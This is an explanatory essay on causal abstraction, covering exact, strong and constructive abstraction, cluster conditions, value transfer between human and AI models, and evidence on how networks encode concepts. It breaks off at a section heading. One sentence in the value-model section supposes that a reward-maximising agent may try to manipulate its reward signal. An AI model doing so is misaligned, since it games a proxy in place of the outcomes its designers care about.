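# Variable Clusters and Distributed Representations in Causal Abstraction

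## What is causal abstraction, and why would anyone use it to carry values across models?

Causal abstraction is a theory of how causal models that describe the same system at different levels of detail relate to each other. For example, a physicist can describe a litre of gas by the motions of about 10²² molecules, or by its temperature and pressure. The theory gives conditions under which the coarser description is a faithful summary of the finer one, meaning that their predictions agree when someone intervenes in the system.

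Most later work builds on the definition of causal abstraction in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017). Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern then tightened that definition. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposed the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field of explaining what a neural network does by finding an understandable algorithm inside it.

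A more speculative use of causal abstraction is to translate human values into an AI system's model of the world. People state what they want in terms of their own model, which contains patients, trees and other people's happiness. The AI may use a different and much more detailed model. If the human model is a faithful summary of the AI's, the map between them could also translate the human's preferences into the AI's terms.

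### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation, called its mechanism, that fixes its value from the values of other variables. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, the variable X takes whole numbers from 0 to 9, and its mechanism is the constant 0. The variable Y is true or false, and its mechanism makes it true exactly when X is greater than 5. A state of a model assigns a value to every variable, and Solve(M) is the state that satisfies all the equations of a model M. A model with causal loops can have several such states or none, but the models here have no loops, so each has exactly one. In the example, Solve(M) is X = 0, Y = false.

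A hard intervention fixes chosen variables by replacing their equations with constants, and lets the other mechanisms run. M_I denotes the model altered by intervention I. Setting X to 7 makes Y true, but setting Y to true leaves X at 0, because the equation for X does not mention Y. The model is causal because its equations have a direction, unlike a table of which values tend to occur together.

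An intervention in a model represents something that someone could do, at least in principle. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, where setting a bulb's variable to "off" corresponds to removing the bulb. Someone who cannot reach the switch and has no curtains can only remove one or both bulbs. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore make the list of allowed interventions part of the model itself, and much depends on which interventions it includes.

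### When two models agree

Take a low-level model L and a high-level model H of the same system. Two maps connect them. The state map τ turns each state of L into a state of H, as when one computes a temperature from the motions of all the particles. The intervention map ω matches low-level interventions with high-level ones. H is an exact transformation of L under the pair (τ, ω) if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

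τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I)).

The left side is the result of carrying out I in the fine model L, letting the mechanisms run, and then abstracting the resulting state with τ. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then running the coarse model H. The condition requires both sides to be the same high-level state for every intervention on the list. Rubenstein and colleagues state it for probability distributions over states. The version above is for models without chance, and Geiger and colleagues use it for neural networks.

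Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the condition with an election. The low-level model has a variable for each of 99 voters, one for each of two advertisements that a campaign may run, and one for the total vote. In the high-level model, the voters become three groups of 33, each with a vote count, and the total becomes a variable for who won. The state map adds up votes, and the intervention map leaves decisions about advertisements unchanged. Running an advertisement in the low-level model and then counting votes by group gives the same result as running it in the high-level model. But the example depends on allowing only a few interventions. If someone could force voter 3 to vote yes, that intervention would have no obvious counterpart in the high-level model, since one vote does not fix a group's count.

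An example from medicine shows how the commuting condition can fail. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but diet trials gave contradictory results, some finding that higher cholesterol raised the risk and others that it lowered it. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, the current consensus is that one kind of cholesterol (LDL) is harmful and another (HDL) is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so no single mechanism from total cholesterol to heart disease can reproduce both. Total cholesterol can be computed from the finer variables, but a valid causal summary must also satisfy the commuting condition.

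Rubenstein and colleagues also place two requirements on ω. Every intervention in H must correspond to at least one low-level intervention. The mapping must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention consists of another plus a further step, the same must hold of their high-level images. They give an example that violates the second requirement. The low-level model has variables X₁ and X₂, and the high-level model has only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 corresponds to setting the sum to 1, and setting both variables to 0 corresponds to setting the sum to 0. The second low-level intervention adds a step to the first, but their high-level images conflict because they set the sum to different values.

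Even with these demands, the definition is permissive. Beckers and Halpern take two unrelated models, fix the background conditions, and allow only the empty intervention, which does nothing. If τ maps every state of one model to the single state in which the other settles, each model is an exact transformation of the other. The condition constrains the coarse model only under the listed interventions, so a short list can make the condition nearly worthless. They therefore propose a series of stricter definitions in which τ determines ω, so that nobody can choose ω to hide a mismatch. The strictest, constructive abstraction, computes each high-level variable from its own separate cluster of low-level variables.

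### A neural network is a causal model

The theory applies to neural networks with very little adjustment. The variables are the network's units, or neurons, and their values are activations. In a simple feed-forward network, a unit's mechanism takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and replaces a negative result with zero. Feeding the network an input is a hard intervention on its first layer.

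Geiger and colleagues work through a complete example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. As a causal model, it has four input variables, two intermediate variables and one output variable. Their network for the same task has eight input neurons, twenty-four intermediate neurons and two output neurons, and they set its weights by hand to carry out the algorithm.

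They then checked the commuting condition on every intervention in a defined family, and the network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, each of which can be run normally. One can also run the network on one input while overwriting the neurons for one intermediate variable with their activations on another input, which gives 81², or 6,561, combinations of inputs. Overwriting the neurons for both intermediate variables, each from its own source input, gives 81³, or 531,441.

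That result was guaranteed because the researchers had set the weights themselves. For a trained network, looking at the weights is not enough to tell whether a given algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Experiments can test this, because an experimenter can set any unit to any value and observe exactly what follows, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

### Values that depend on a model

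The worry about values predates this work on networks. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent with a utility function, which assigns each possible state a number according to its desirability. The states are part of the agent's ontology, which here means its model of the environment. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent whose model is based on classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but in a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

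*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes the same difficulty from the designer's side. A designer can write a utility function for certain kinds of objects and let the agent learn its own model of the environment, but the specification may match nothing in the learned model. Hibbard writes that the agent then fails or keeps searching for structures that fit.

One solution is to define the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

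John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) considers the same difficulty for two agents with different models, rather than one agent that changes its mind. Wentworth represents a human as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. Most variables in that model are latent, meaning the human infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and strangers' feelings are all latent, since only light reaches the eye. Human values are mostly a function of these latent variables.

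People care about the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. It might conclude that people mind mass killings mainly when the killings appear in the news, so the AI should not aim at the estimate. But the things people value exist as variables only in the human's model, and some may have no counterpart outside it. For example, a person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy. If the AI adopts the human's model, it may predict badly, and if it uses a better model, that model may lack the inputs to the utility function. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the human's model, and to explain what "correspond" means.

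*Embedded Agency* (2019), which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, offers some reassurance about how often this would be a problem in practice. It observes that human values are not defined at the low level, so people keep them even when their knowledge of that level changes radically. For example, people still wanted warm houses after the discovery of quantum mechanics. Wentworth accepts part of this. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even a very alien model would probably have some way of recognising it. The concept "ghost" is less likely to have a counterpart. But the observation does not provide the map itself, or a way to tell in advance which concepts will survive.

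A later paper, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), gives a partial answer. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about a pair of observable quantities but explain them through different latent variables. It assumes that each agent's latent variable accounts for all of the dependence between the two observables. The first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variable the second agent uses, exactly when the first agent's variable can be recovered from either observable alone. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because two distant portions of the gas are independent given the temperature, and either portion is enough to determine it.

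The proof is short. Anything that both observables reveal must pass through whatever accounts for the dependence between them, so the second agent's variable must contain it. Conversely, the second agent could use either observable itself as its latent variable, so a guarantee that covers both choices requires the first agent's variable to be readable from each. The theorem also tolerates small errors in its conditions. It implies that values about a concept with many independent traces in the world are safer to translate than values about a concept with a single trace. But the theorem covers only prediction, not interventions, and an AI that acts on human values will intervene constantly.

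### Value transfer and its certificate

Wentworth had also reviewed Beckers and Halpern's work, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, where the key requirement is that the two models yield the same predictions wherever both make one. Their framework suggests a concrete form for the correspondence that the pointers problem asks for. Let U_H be the human's utility function over states of the high-level model. Value transfer defines a utility function for the low-level model by

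U_L = U_H∘τ.

To evaluate a low-level state, we apply τ to find the corresponding high-level state, then use the human's utility for that state. τ must map from the new, low-level model to the old, high-level one because the human's utility function is defined only over the old model's states.

De Blanc had already proposed a transfer of this form, using a map φ from the new ontology to the old that may assign probabilities to several old states at once. He chose φ by a test similar to the commuting condition. For each action, translating a state from the new model into the old, predicting the result there, and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The same should hold starting from the old model. His program searched for the pair of maps, one in each direction, with the smallest total error.

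De Blanc tried his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to stand at the right end, and then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the new middle cell was split about evenly between the two old inner cells (0.503 and 0.496). The transferred utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which matches the agent's original goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. It also favors maps that lose little information when going from one model to the other and back, which suits models of similar size. A human's model is likely to be far coarser than an advanced AI's, and an exact transformation fits that case better because τ can discard detail as long as it preserves the causal predictions.

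Writing down U_H∘τ guarantees nothing by itself. Any τ yields some U_L, including a τ that reads the wrong quantity. A certificate for the transfer would be the further claim that (τ, ω) is an exact transformation over a stated list of interventions. Applying U_H to both sides of the commuting condition then gives

U_L(Solve(L_I)) = U_H(Solve(H_ω(I))).

So the transferred utility of what the AI expects from an action equals the human's utility for what the human's model predicts from the corresponding action. If the human, reasoning correctly within H, would prefer ω(I) to ω(J), then I ranks above J under U_L. The same holds for expected utilities under the probabilistic version of the condition.

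This claim is substantial, but it covers only the listed interventions. It relates two models to each other, so it does not show that the AI's model is true, that U_H captures what the human wants, or that the AI acts on U_L. It also requires the human's model to be correct about what it includes. Suppose somebody wants to avoid heart disease and thinks only in terms of total cholesterol. Heart disease is a variable in both models, so the transferred utility is well defined. The human would rank a diet that raises LDL equal to one that raises HDL by the same amount, while U_L would rank them far apart. No certificate is available here, yet U_L is the better guide to choosing a diet. A failed certificate shows that the two models predict different consequences, but not which model should be revised.

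### The world model and the activations

The phrase "the AI's low-level model" can mean either the AI's world model, whose variables are about the world, such as a patient's blood chemistry, or the network itself, whose variables are activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) distinguishes the two. It says a network contains a world model when a simple function maps its activations to a simplified description of the world. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room, the description is a floor plan with the robot's position on it, and the function reads that position from the activations. In a real network, which other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, a single neuron tracked whether the writer's sentiment was positive or negative, so the function only has to read one number.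 Li and colleagues require the function to be simple because a very complicated one might perform the relevant computation itself, and its existence would then reveal little about the network.

Two theoretical results suggest that capable systems have world models of the right kind. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to extract a world model from a general agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The first result holds for any architecture, so it cannot show where in the activations the causal model is or what form it takes.

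A certificate covers different things depending on whether L is the world model or the network. An intervention on the world model is an action in the world, such as giving a drug, while an intervention on the network overwrites activations. A complete transfer needs a link from activations to the AI's variables and another from those variables to the human's. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations compose, so the whole chain is exact if both links are exact and their interventions on the AI's variables match. One can therefore study each link separately. Interpretability experiments mostly concern the first.

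### An invented example: the clinic

An invented example shows that first link on its own. A human's model of a clinic contains two binary variables, W and R. W is 1 if the patient has recovered, and R is 1 if the patient's chart lists them as recovered. Treatment sets W. A clerk sets R and can make mistakes in either direction, so all four combinations are possible. W determines whether the patient goes home, and R determines whether the clinic sends a bill. The human cares about the patient's recovery, not the chart, so U_H = W.

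Suppose that an AI's world model contains the same two variables, so that the human and the AI already share their concepts. The network encodes W and R in the activations of two neurons:

h₁ = (W + R)/√2 and h₂ = (W − R)/√2.

The low-level model is the network, and an intervention on it sets h₁, h₂ or both. The four states are these:

| Patient and chart | W | R | h₁ | h₂ | U_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
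| Not recovered, chart correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not recovered, chart wrong | 0 | 1 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | −1/√2 ≈ −0.71 | 0 |
| Recovered, chart wrong | 1 | 0 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 1 |
| Recovered, chart correct | 1 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

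## Why does constructive abstraction demand disjoint clusters?

Beckers and Halpern started from exact transformation and tightened it in steps, adding the cluster condition last. The first steps exclude pairs of models that met the previous definition but plainly should not have. The next step, strong abstraction, removes the freedom to choose which interventions count, so that the definition relates the models themselves.

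Their models contain background variables, whose values no equation sets, such as each voter's leanings in the election example. A context u gives a value to every background variable, and Solve(L_I, u) is the state that results from intervention I in that context. The two unrelated models described earlier passed as transformations of each other because the test looked at only one context in each. The obvious repair is to demand agreement in every context. Some function τ_U must match low-level contexts with high-level ones so that, for every context u and every allowed intervention I,

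τ(Solve(L_I, u)) = Solve(H_ω(I), τ_U(u)).

Beckers and Halpern call this a uniform transformation. It is still too permissive, for two reasons.

### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

Two models can be uniform transformations of each other even if one variable causes another in only one of them. Suppose models A and B have the same binary variables, X₁ and X₂. In A, X₂ copies X₁, while in B neither variable affects the other. The only allowed interventions in A set X₁, and the only allowed interventions in B set both variables to the same value. Let τ map every state to itself, and let ω match "set X₁ to 1" in A with "set both to 1" in B, and likewise for 0. Matched interventions then always produce the same state in both models, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

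The fault lies in ω. If τ leaves states unchanged, then "set X₁ to 1" ought to correspond to "set X₁ to 1", and under that matching the two models visibly disagree. Beckers and Halpern therefore compute ω from τ. Let X ← x be the intervention that sets the variables X to the values x, and let Rst(x) be the set of all states in which X has those values, whether or not the mechanisms would ever produce them. Then

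ω_τ(X ← x) = Y ← y exactly when τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

If τ maps the low-level states that an intervention leaves open onto exactly the high-level states in which Y equals y, then that intervention corresponds to setting Y to y. At most one high-level intervention can meet this condition. If none does, ω_τ is undefined for that low-level intervention.

In the election, suppose someone sets all 33 votes in a group, 20 of them to yes. The possible high-level states are then exactly those in which the group's count is 20, so this intervention corresponds to setting the count to 20. If someone sets only voter 3's vote to yes, the count can be anything from 1 to 33. No high-level intervention allows exactly that range, so ω_τ is undefined for this intervention.

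The other weakness of uniform transformations is that the "high-level" model can contain more detail than the low-level one. For example, we can add to any model a switch that acts on every other variable. The old equations hold while the switch is on, and the variables behave arbitrarily while it is off. If τ copies the low-level state and adds "switch on", the larger model is a uniform transformation of the smaller, even though nothing in the smaller model corresponds to the switch being off. Beckers and Halpern exclude such cases by requiring τ to be surjective, meaning it reaches every high-level state.

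Together these repairs give the definition of τ-abstraction. H, with its allowed interventions, is a τ-abstraction of L if τ is surjective, some surjective τ_U satisfies the equation above with ω = ω_τ, and the allowed interventions in H are exactly the images under ω_τ of the allowed interventions in L.

### Every high-level intervention must be possible

A τ-abstraction can use a short list of interventions. Strong abstraction requires the low-level list to contain every hard intervention for which ω_τ is defined. The equation must hold for all of them, and their images must include every possible hard intervention on H.

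Several reasonable-looking summaries fail this test. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level variables are an object's speed v, height h and mass m, and the high-level variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting the mass to a positive value leaves any pair of energies possible, because speed and height can still vary, so ω_τ maps this intervention to the empty intervention. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies. The summary becomes a τ-abstraction if the list of allowed interventions contains only the empty intervention and those that set speed, height and mass together.

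A second example has three independent binary variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃. The high-level variable Y₁ is "X₁ or X₃", and Y₂ is "X₂ or X₃". Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. For instance, setting X₁ to 1 sets Y₁ to 1, and setting both X₁ and X₃ to 0 sets Y₁ to 0. But setting X₃ alone to 0 leaves all four combinations of Y₁ and Y₂ possible, so it should count as not intervening on either, yet it can change both when X₃ would otherwise have been 1.

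A final example is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, with one high-level variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, or 2,500 pixels. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. A low-level intervention can therefore set both counts together, but it cannot fix one and leave every value of the other open. Beckers and Halpern note that a single variable, counting the black pixels that lie in either half, would give a strong abstraction.

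### What separate clusters secure

In all three failures, two high-level variables draw on the same low-level variable. Constructive abstraction forbids this. H, with variables Y₁, …, Yₙ, is a constructive abstraction of L if it is a strong abstraction and the low-level variables divide into non-overlapping clusters C₁, …, Cₙ, plus a remainder that may be empty, such that

τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ), where τᵢ computes Yᵢ from Cᵢ alone.

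τ ignores the variables in the remainder.

With this structure, we can set each high-level variable by itself. We set Yᵢ to y by overwriting the cluster Cᵢ with values that τᵢ maps to y. No other high-level variable is computed directly from Cᵢ, so ω_τ maps this intervention to one that sets only Yᵢ. Other high-level variables may still change as causal effects of Yᵢ, and the equation holds only if they change correctly.

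Settings of different variables also combine freely, because they overwrite different parts of the system. If H has ten binary variables, an experimenter only needs to know twenty settings, two for each variable, to carry out all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 hard interventions on H, since each variable can be set to 0, set to 1, or left alone.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, center their definition on this correspondence. An exact transformation maps particular interventions from L to H, whereas Lorenz and Tull map questions from H to L. For example, they map "What follows if someone sets Y₁ and Y₂?" to "What follows if someone sets C₁ and C₂?" before anyone has chosen the values.

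Lorenz and Tull's version also avoids an awkward consequence of the rule for ω_τ. Suppose a cluster contains two real numbers and τ takes their average. Setting only one of the numbers leaves every average possible, so the rule matches this intervention with doing nothing, even though it usually shifts the average. Beckers and Halpern count averaging as a constructive abstraction, but it qualifies only if one compares just the interventions that set whole clusters, as Lorenz and Tull do.

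The same translation works for counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in the same context under a different intervention. Lorenz and Tull restate a definition by Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim that translates such a question to the low level by replacing each high-level variable with its cluster. Without clusters, it is unclear which low-level question corresponds to "What would Y₂ have been if Y₁ had been 0?", because no set of low-level variables stands for Y₁ and not for Y₂. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) presents an algorithm that starts from a low-level model and a state map with clusters, and builds a high-level model that agrees with the low-level one on all corresponding questions. The algorithm reconstructs any detail that τ has discarded but the low-level mechanisms need as input.

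Clusters must not overlap, and the variables within each cluster must also have matching effects. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) works out this second condition for models where all mechanisms are linear and each high-level variable is a weighted sum of its cluster's variables. In the simplest case, where the affected cluster is a single variable, each member's direct effect on that variable must be proportional to its weight in the sum. Total cholesterol gives LDL and HDL equal weights, but their effects on heart disease have opposite signs, so they cannot form a cluster.

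### Three operations that build any constructive abstraction

Geiger and colleagues show that every constructive abstraction breaks down into three operations. Marginalization drops a variable and links its causes directly to its effects. Variable merge combines several variables into one, whose values are lists of the original variables' values. Value merge treats several values of a variable as a single value.

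A small model that finds the larger of two non-negative numbers, A and B, illustrates all three. P is A − B, with a negative result replaced by zero, as in the network units described earlier. Q is B − A, treated the same way. The other two variables are

S = A + B and M = (P + Q + S)/2.

P + Q is the gap between the two numbers, so M is the larger of them. If A = 7 and B = 3, then P = 4, Q = 0, S = 10 and M = 7.

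Marginalization drops S, leaving M = (P + Q + A + B)/2. Variable merge combines P and Q into the pair (P, Q). Value merge then treats pairs with the same sum as one value, so (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 3) all become D = 4. The high-level model has the variables A, B, D and M, with D = |A − B| and M = (D + A + B)/2. Its clusters are {A}, {B}, {P, Q} and {M}, and S is the remainder.

Suppose an intervention keeps A = 7 and B = 3 but overwrites P and Q with 2 and 4. The low-level model then gives M = (2 + 4 + 10)/2 = 8, and the high-level model gives the same result when D is set to 6. The value merge works because M depends on P and Q only through their sum. A merge that kept only which number was larger would fail, because it would treat gaps of 1 and 4 as the same value even though they lead to different values of M.

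Marginalization needs more care in probabilistic models. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) allows a variable to be deleted only if it directly affects at most one other variable. Deleting a common cause would leave its effects correlated, with nothing in the remaining model to explain the correlation.

### The clinic has no separate clusters

The clinic's network stores W (recovery) and R (the chart) in two neurons, h₁ = (W + R)/√2 and h₂ = (W − R)/√2. With disjoint clusters, one neuron would have to go to W and the other to R, but neither neuron alone determines either variable. Whether or not the patient has recovered, h₁ is about 0.71 when the chart is wrong, and h₂ is 0 when the chart is correct. Computing either variable takes both neurons, since W = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and R = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

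Setting one variable alone is impossible too. Suppose an experimenter wants to set W to 0 without disturbing R. A hard intervention writes the same constants whatever the starting state, so a single intervention has to work from all four. The table gives, for each choice of neurons to overwrite, two starting states that defeat it:

| Neurons overwritten | Starting states (W, R) | Neuron left alone | Results wanted (W, R) |
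|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | h₂ = 0 in both | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| h₂ | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | h₁ ≈ 0.71 in both | (0, 1) and (0, 0) |
| h₁ and h₂ | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | none | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |

In every row, the two starting states lead to the same final activations, but the required results differ. No state map can fix this, because a state map gives each set of activations only one interpretation. The same argument applies to R.

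A change that depends on the current activations does work. Subtracting 0.71 from both neurons turns a recovered patient into one who has not recovered, regardless of what is on the chart. It moves (1, 1) to (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 0). This change is not a hard intervention, because the new values depend on the old ones. Geiger and colleagues identify this as the general obstacle to describing quantities spread over overlapping sets of variables. They extend the theory to operations that turn old mechanisms into new ones. Some of these operations act as hard interventions on a translated set of variables.

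Overwriting both neurons does set W and R together, so the clinic's network still supports an exact transformation if the list of interventions contains only the empty intervention and joint settings of W and R. A certificate for value transfer over that list would not cover any action that changes one of the two variables and leaves the other to its own mechanism.

### Does strong abstraction already imply clusters?

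Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps given "a few minor technical conditions". If they were right, requiring every high-level intervention to be possible would be enough to produce clusters, and a separate cluster condition would add nothing.

Massidda and colleagues prove the conjecture for linear models with a linear state map, assuming that effects along different paths never cancel. Suppose for contradiction that two high-level variables both draw on a low-level variable V. In a model without loops, at least one of the two has no effect on the other. Call that one Y₁ and the other Y₂. An intervention that sets Y₁ must fix every low-level variable that Y₁ draws on, because any variable left free would change with the context and make Y₁ change too. The intervention therefore fixes V, which disturbs Y₂. This is a contradiction, because Y₁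 has no effect on Y₂.

Englberger and Dhami say that they have examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. In one of them, the low-level variables are the two axes of a plane, and the plane stores two concepts along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the axes. This is the clinic's encoding with real numbers in place of 0 and 1. Under Beckers and Halpern's definition, each high-level intervention needs a low-level hard intervention that realises it:

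| High-level intervention | Low-level hard intervention |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Set both concepts | Set both axes |
| Set one concept | None exists |

Fixing the value on one axis leaves a line of possible values along which both concepts vary. An intervention that sets only one concept would have to leave a line along which that concept stays constant, and no such line is parallel to an axis. The example is a τ-abstraction for a short list of interventions but not a strong abstraction, so it does not refute the conjecture. The other example, which puts three concepts in the same plane, fails even earlier because a linear map from two dimensions cannot produce every combination of three values.

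Part of the disagreement is over what "strong" means. Lorenz and Tull also define a strong causal abstraction, but they accept any kind of low-level intervention and do not derive ω from τ. Their definition allows changes that depend on the current activations, so a rotated encoding can be strong without being constructive.

### A counterexample that works after a repair

Wentworth doubted the conjecture and, after withdrawing an earlier example about fluids, proposed one with scrambled variables. The low-level model has variables X₁, …, Xₙ, a random permutation, and variables Y₁, …, Yₙ. The permutation determines which X each Y depends on, and each Y has its own random noise. The state map uses the permutation to put the Ys back in order, so that in the high-level model the first depends on X₁, the second on X₂, and so on.

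The case n = 2 is like sending two messages over two wires, with a switch that determines which wire carries which message. The high-level model contains only the sent and received messages. To compute the received copy of message 1, τ uses the switch setting to select the wire that carries message 1 and takes the value on that wire.

Flipping the switch leaves every high-level state open, so ω_τ matches it with doing nothing. But if each wire has its own noise, flipping the switch gives message 1 the noise of the other wire, which changes the received copy in some contexts. The probabilities stay the same because the noise on both wires has the same distribution. That would satisfy the probabilistic condition of Rubenstein and colleagues, but not Beckers and Halpern's requirement that the two levels agree in every context.

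Without the noise, the example works. Suppose that all the variables are binary and that each wire carries an exact copy of its message. Every high-level intervention then has a low-level hard intervention that realises it:

| High-level intervention | Low-level hard intervention |
|---|---|
| Set message 1 as sent | Set X₁ |
| Set message 2 as sent | Set X₂ |
| Set message 1 as received | Set the switch to "straight" and overwrite wire 1 |
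| Set message 2 as received | Set the switch to "straight" and overwrite wire 2 |
| Set both as received | Set the switch to "straight" and overwrite both wires |

Combining these rows gives all 81 hard interventions on the high-level model. The low-level model has five binary variables, so it has 243 hard interventions, of which 189 have a high-level counterpart under ω_τ. The equation holds for all 189 in every context. The other 54 include overwriting a single wire without setting the switch, which has no counterpart because it does not determine which message changes.

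This is a strong abstraction in the original sense, but it is not constructive, because the clusters for the two received messages overlap. Both messages depend on the switch and on both wires. The conjecture is therefore false without any technical conditions.

Flipping the switch changes both which wire carries message 1 and which wire τ reads for it. These effects cancel, so fixing the switch changes nothing in the high-level model. Massidda and colleagues' proof for linear models assumes that such cancellation does not occur. A similar assumption might be enough to guarantee disjoint clusters in non-linear models, but their proof does not extend to that case.

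The answer to that question does not affect whether rotated encodings qualify. Strong abstraction already requires being able to set W or R alone, and overwriting individual neurons in the clinic's network cannot do this. The network would therefore still fail Beckers and Halpern's definition without the cluster condition. Including the network requires either a wider class of interventions or a different choice of low-level variables.

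## Do neural networks store concepts in single units, in directions or in curved shapes?

The clinic's rotated encoding is a made-up example. Whether the cluster condition excludes real networks depends on how trained networks encode concepts, which researchers have debated since the 1980s.

In a 1986 chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart distinguished local from distributed representations. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed one, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In another chapter, Paul Smolensky described a network's activations in two coordinate systems, one with an axis for each unit and one with an axis for each concept. If a linear map connects the two systems, each concept is a direction in the space of activations.

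Researchers now work with three hypotheses. Each justifies a different kind of alignment map, the invertible change of coordinates that researchers apply to activations before grouping the new coordinates into clusters.

The privileged-basis hypothesis holds that the units themselves are the right variables. A network has a privileged basis if its architecture or training makes the axes of the units special among all the axes one could choose. The linear representation hypothesis gives each concept a direction, or a subspace made up of several directions. On the non-linear hypothesis, some concepts have no subspace of their own. The clinic's two variables, W (recovery) and R (the chart), could be encoded in any of these ways:

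| Hypothesis | Possible encoding | How to read W | Alignment map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged basis | h₁ = W, h₂ = R | h₁ | None needed |
| Linear | h₁ = (W + R)/√2, h₂ = (W − R)/√2 | (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | Rotation or other invertible linear map |
| Non-linear | h₁ = W + R/10, h₂ unused | h₁ rounded to a whole number | Invertible non-linear map |

In the last row, h₁ is 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1, where the whole-number part is W and the first decimal is R. Both concepts lie along a single direction, so no linear map can separate them.

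Each kind of map includes the ones above it. Finding a subspace for a concept therefore does not rule out that the concept has its own units, unless the experimenters also tried to map the concept to units and failed.

### Units

Early evidence was mostly against the idea that networks store concepts in single units. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a high-level model has one variable for cats and another for cars, that unit cannot belong to both variables' clusters.

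Other early evidence suggested that units do matter. The layers of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a long list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Rotating this list and adjusting the weights that write to it and read from it would have almost no effect on what the model computes, so the architecture gives its coordinates no special role. Yet Tim Dettmers and colleagues found in *LLM.int8()* (2022) that a model with 6.7 billion parameters had extremely large values in only about six coordinates. Setting these to zero ruined the model's predictions, while doing the same to randomly chosen coordinates had little effect. A rotation would have spread the large values over many coordinates, so training must have singled out some axes, though this does not show that those axes correspond to concepts.

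The case for single units is stronger in the MLP, a block of neurons in each layer that applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons' values first would change the result, so the architecture creates a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many MLP neurons Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. They scored each neuron's influence on the choice between "are" and "is" on 300 pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They then kept the most influential neurons and fixed all the others at their average values.

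About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly on new sentences, and holding those 200 at fixed values removed nearly all of the preference. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set, did not give a smaller explanation. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions, they initially needed about 100 times as many coordinates as neurons.

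They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones. These 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

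These experiments show that a few units can be enough for a task, but they don't show that those units serve only one concept. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". The cluster condition allows the Houston neuron as long as the high-level model has no separate variable for Houston. The condition becomes harder to satisfy as the high-level model gains variables.

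### Directions and subspaces

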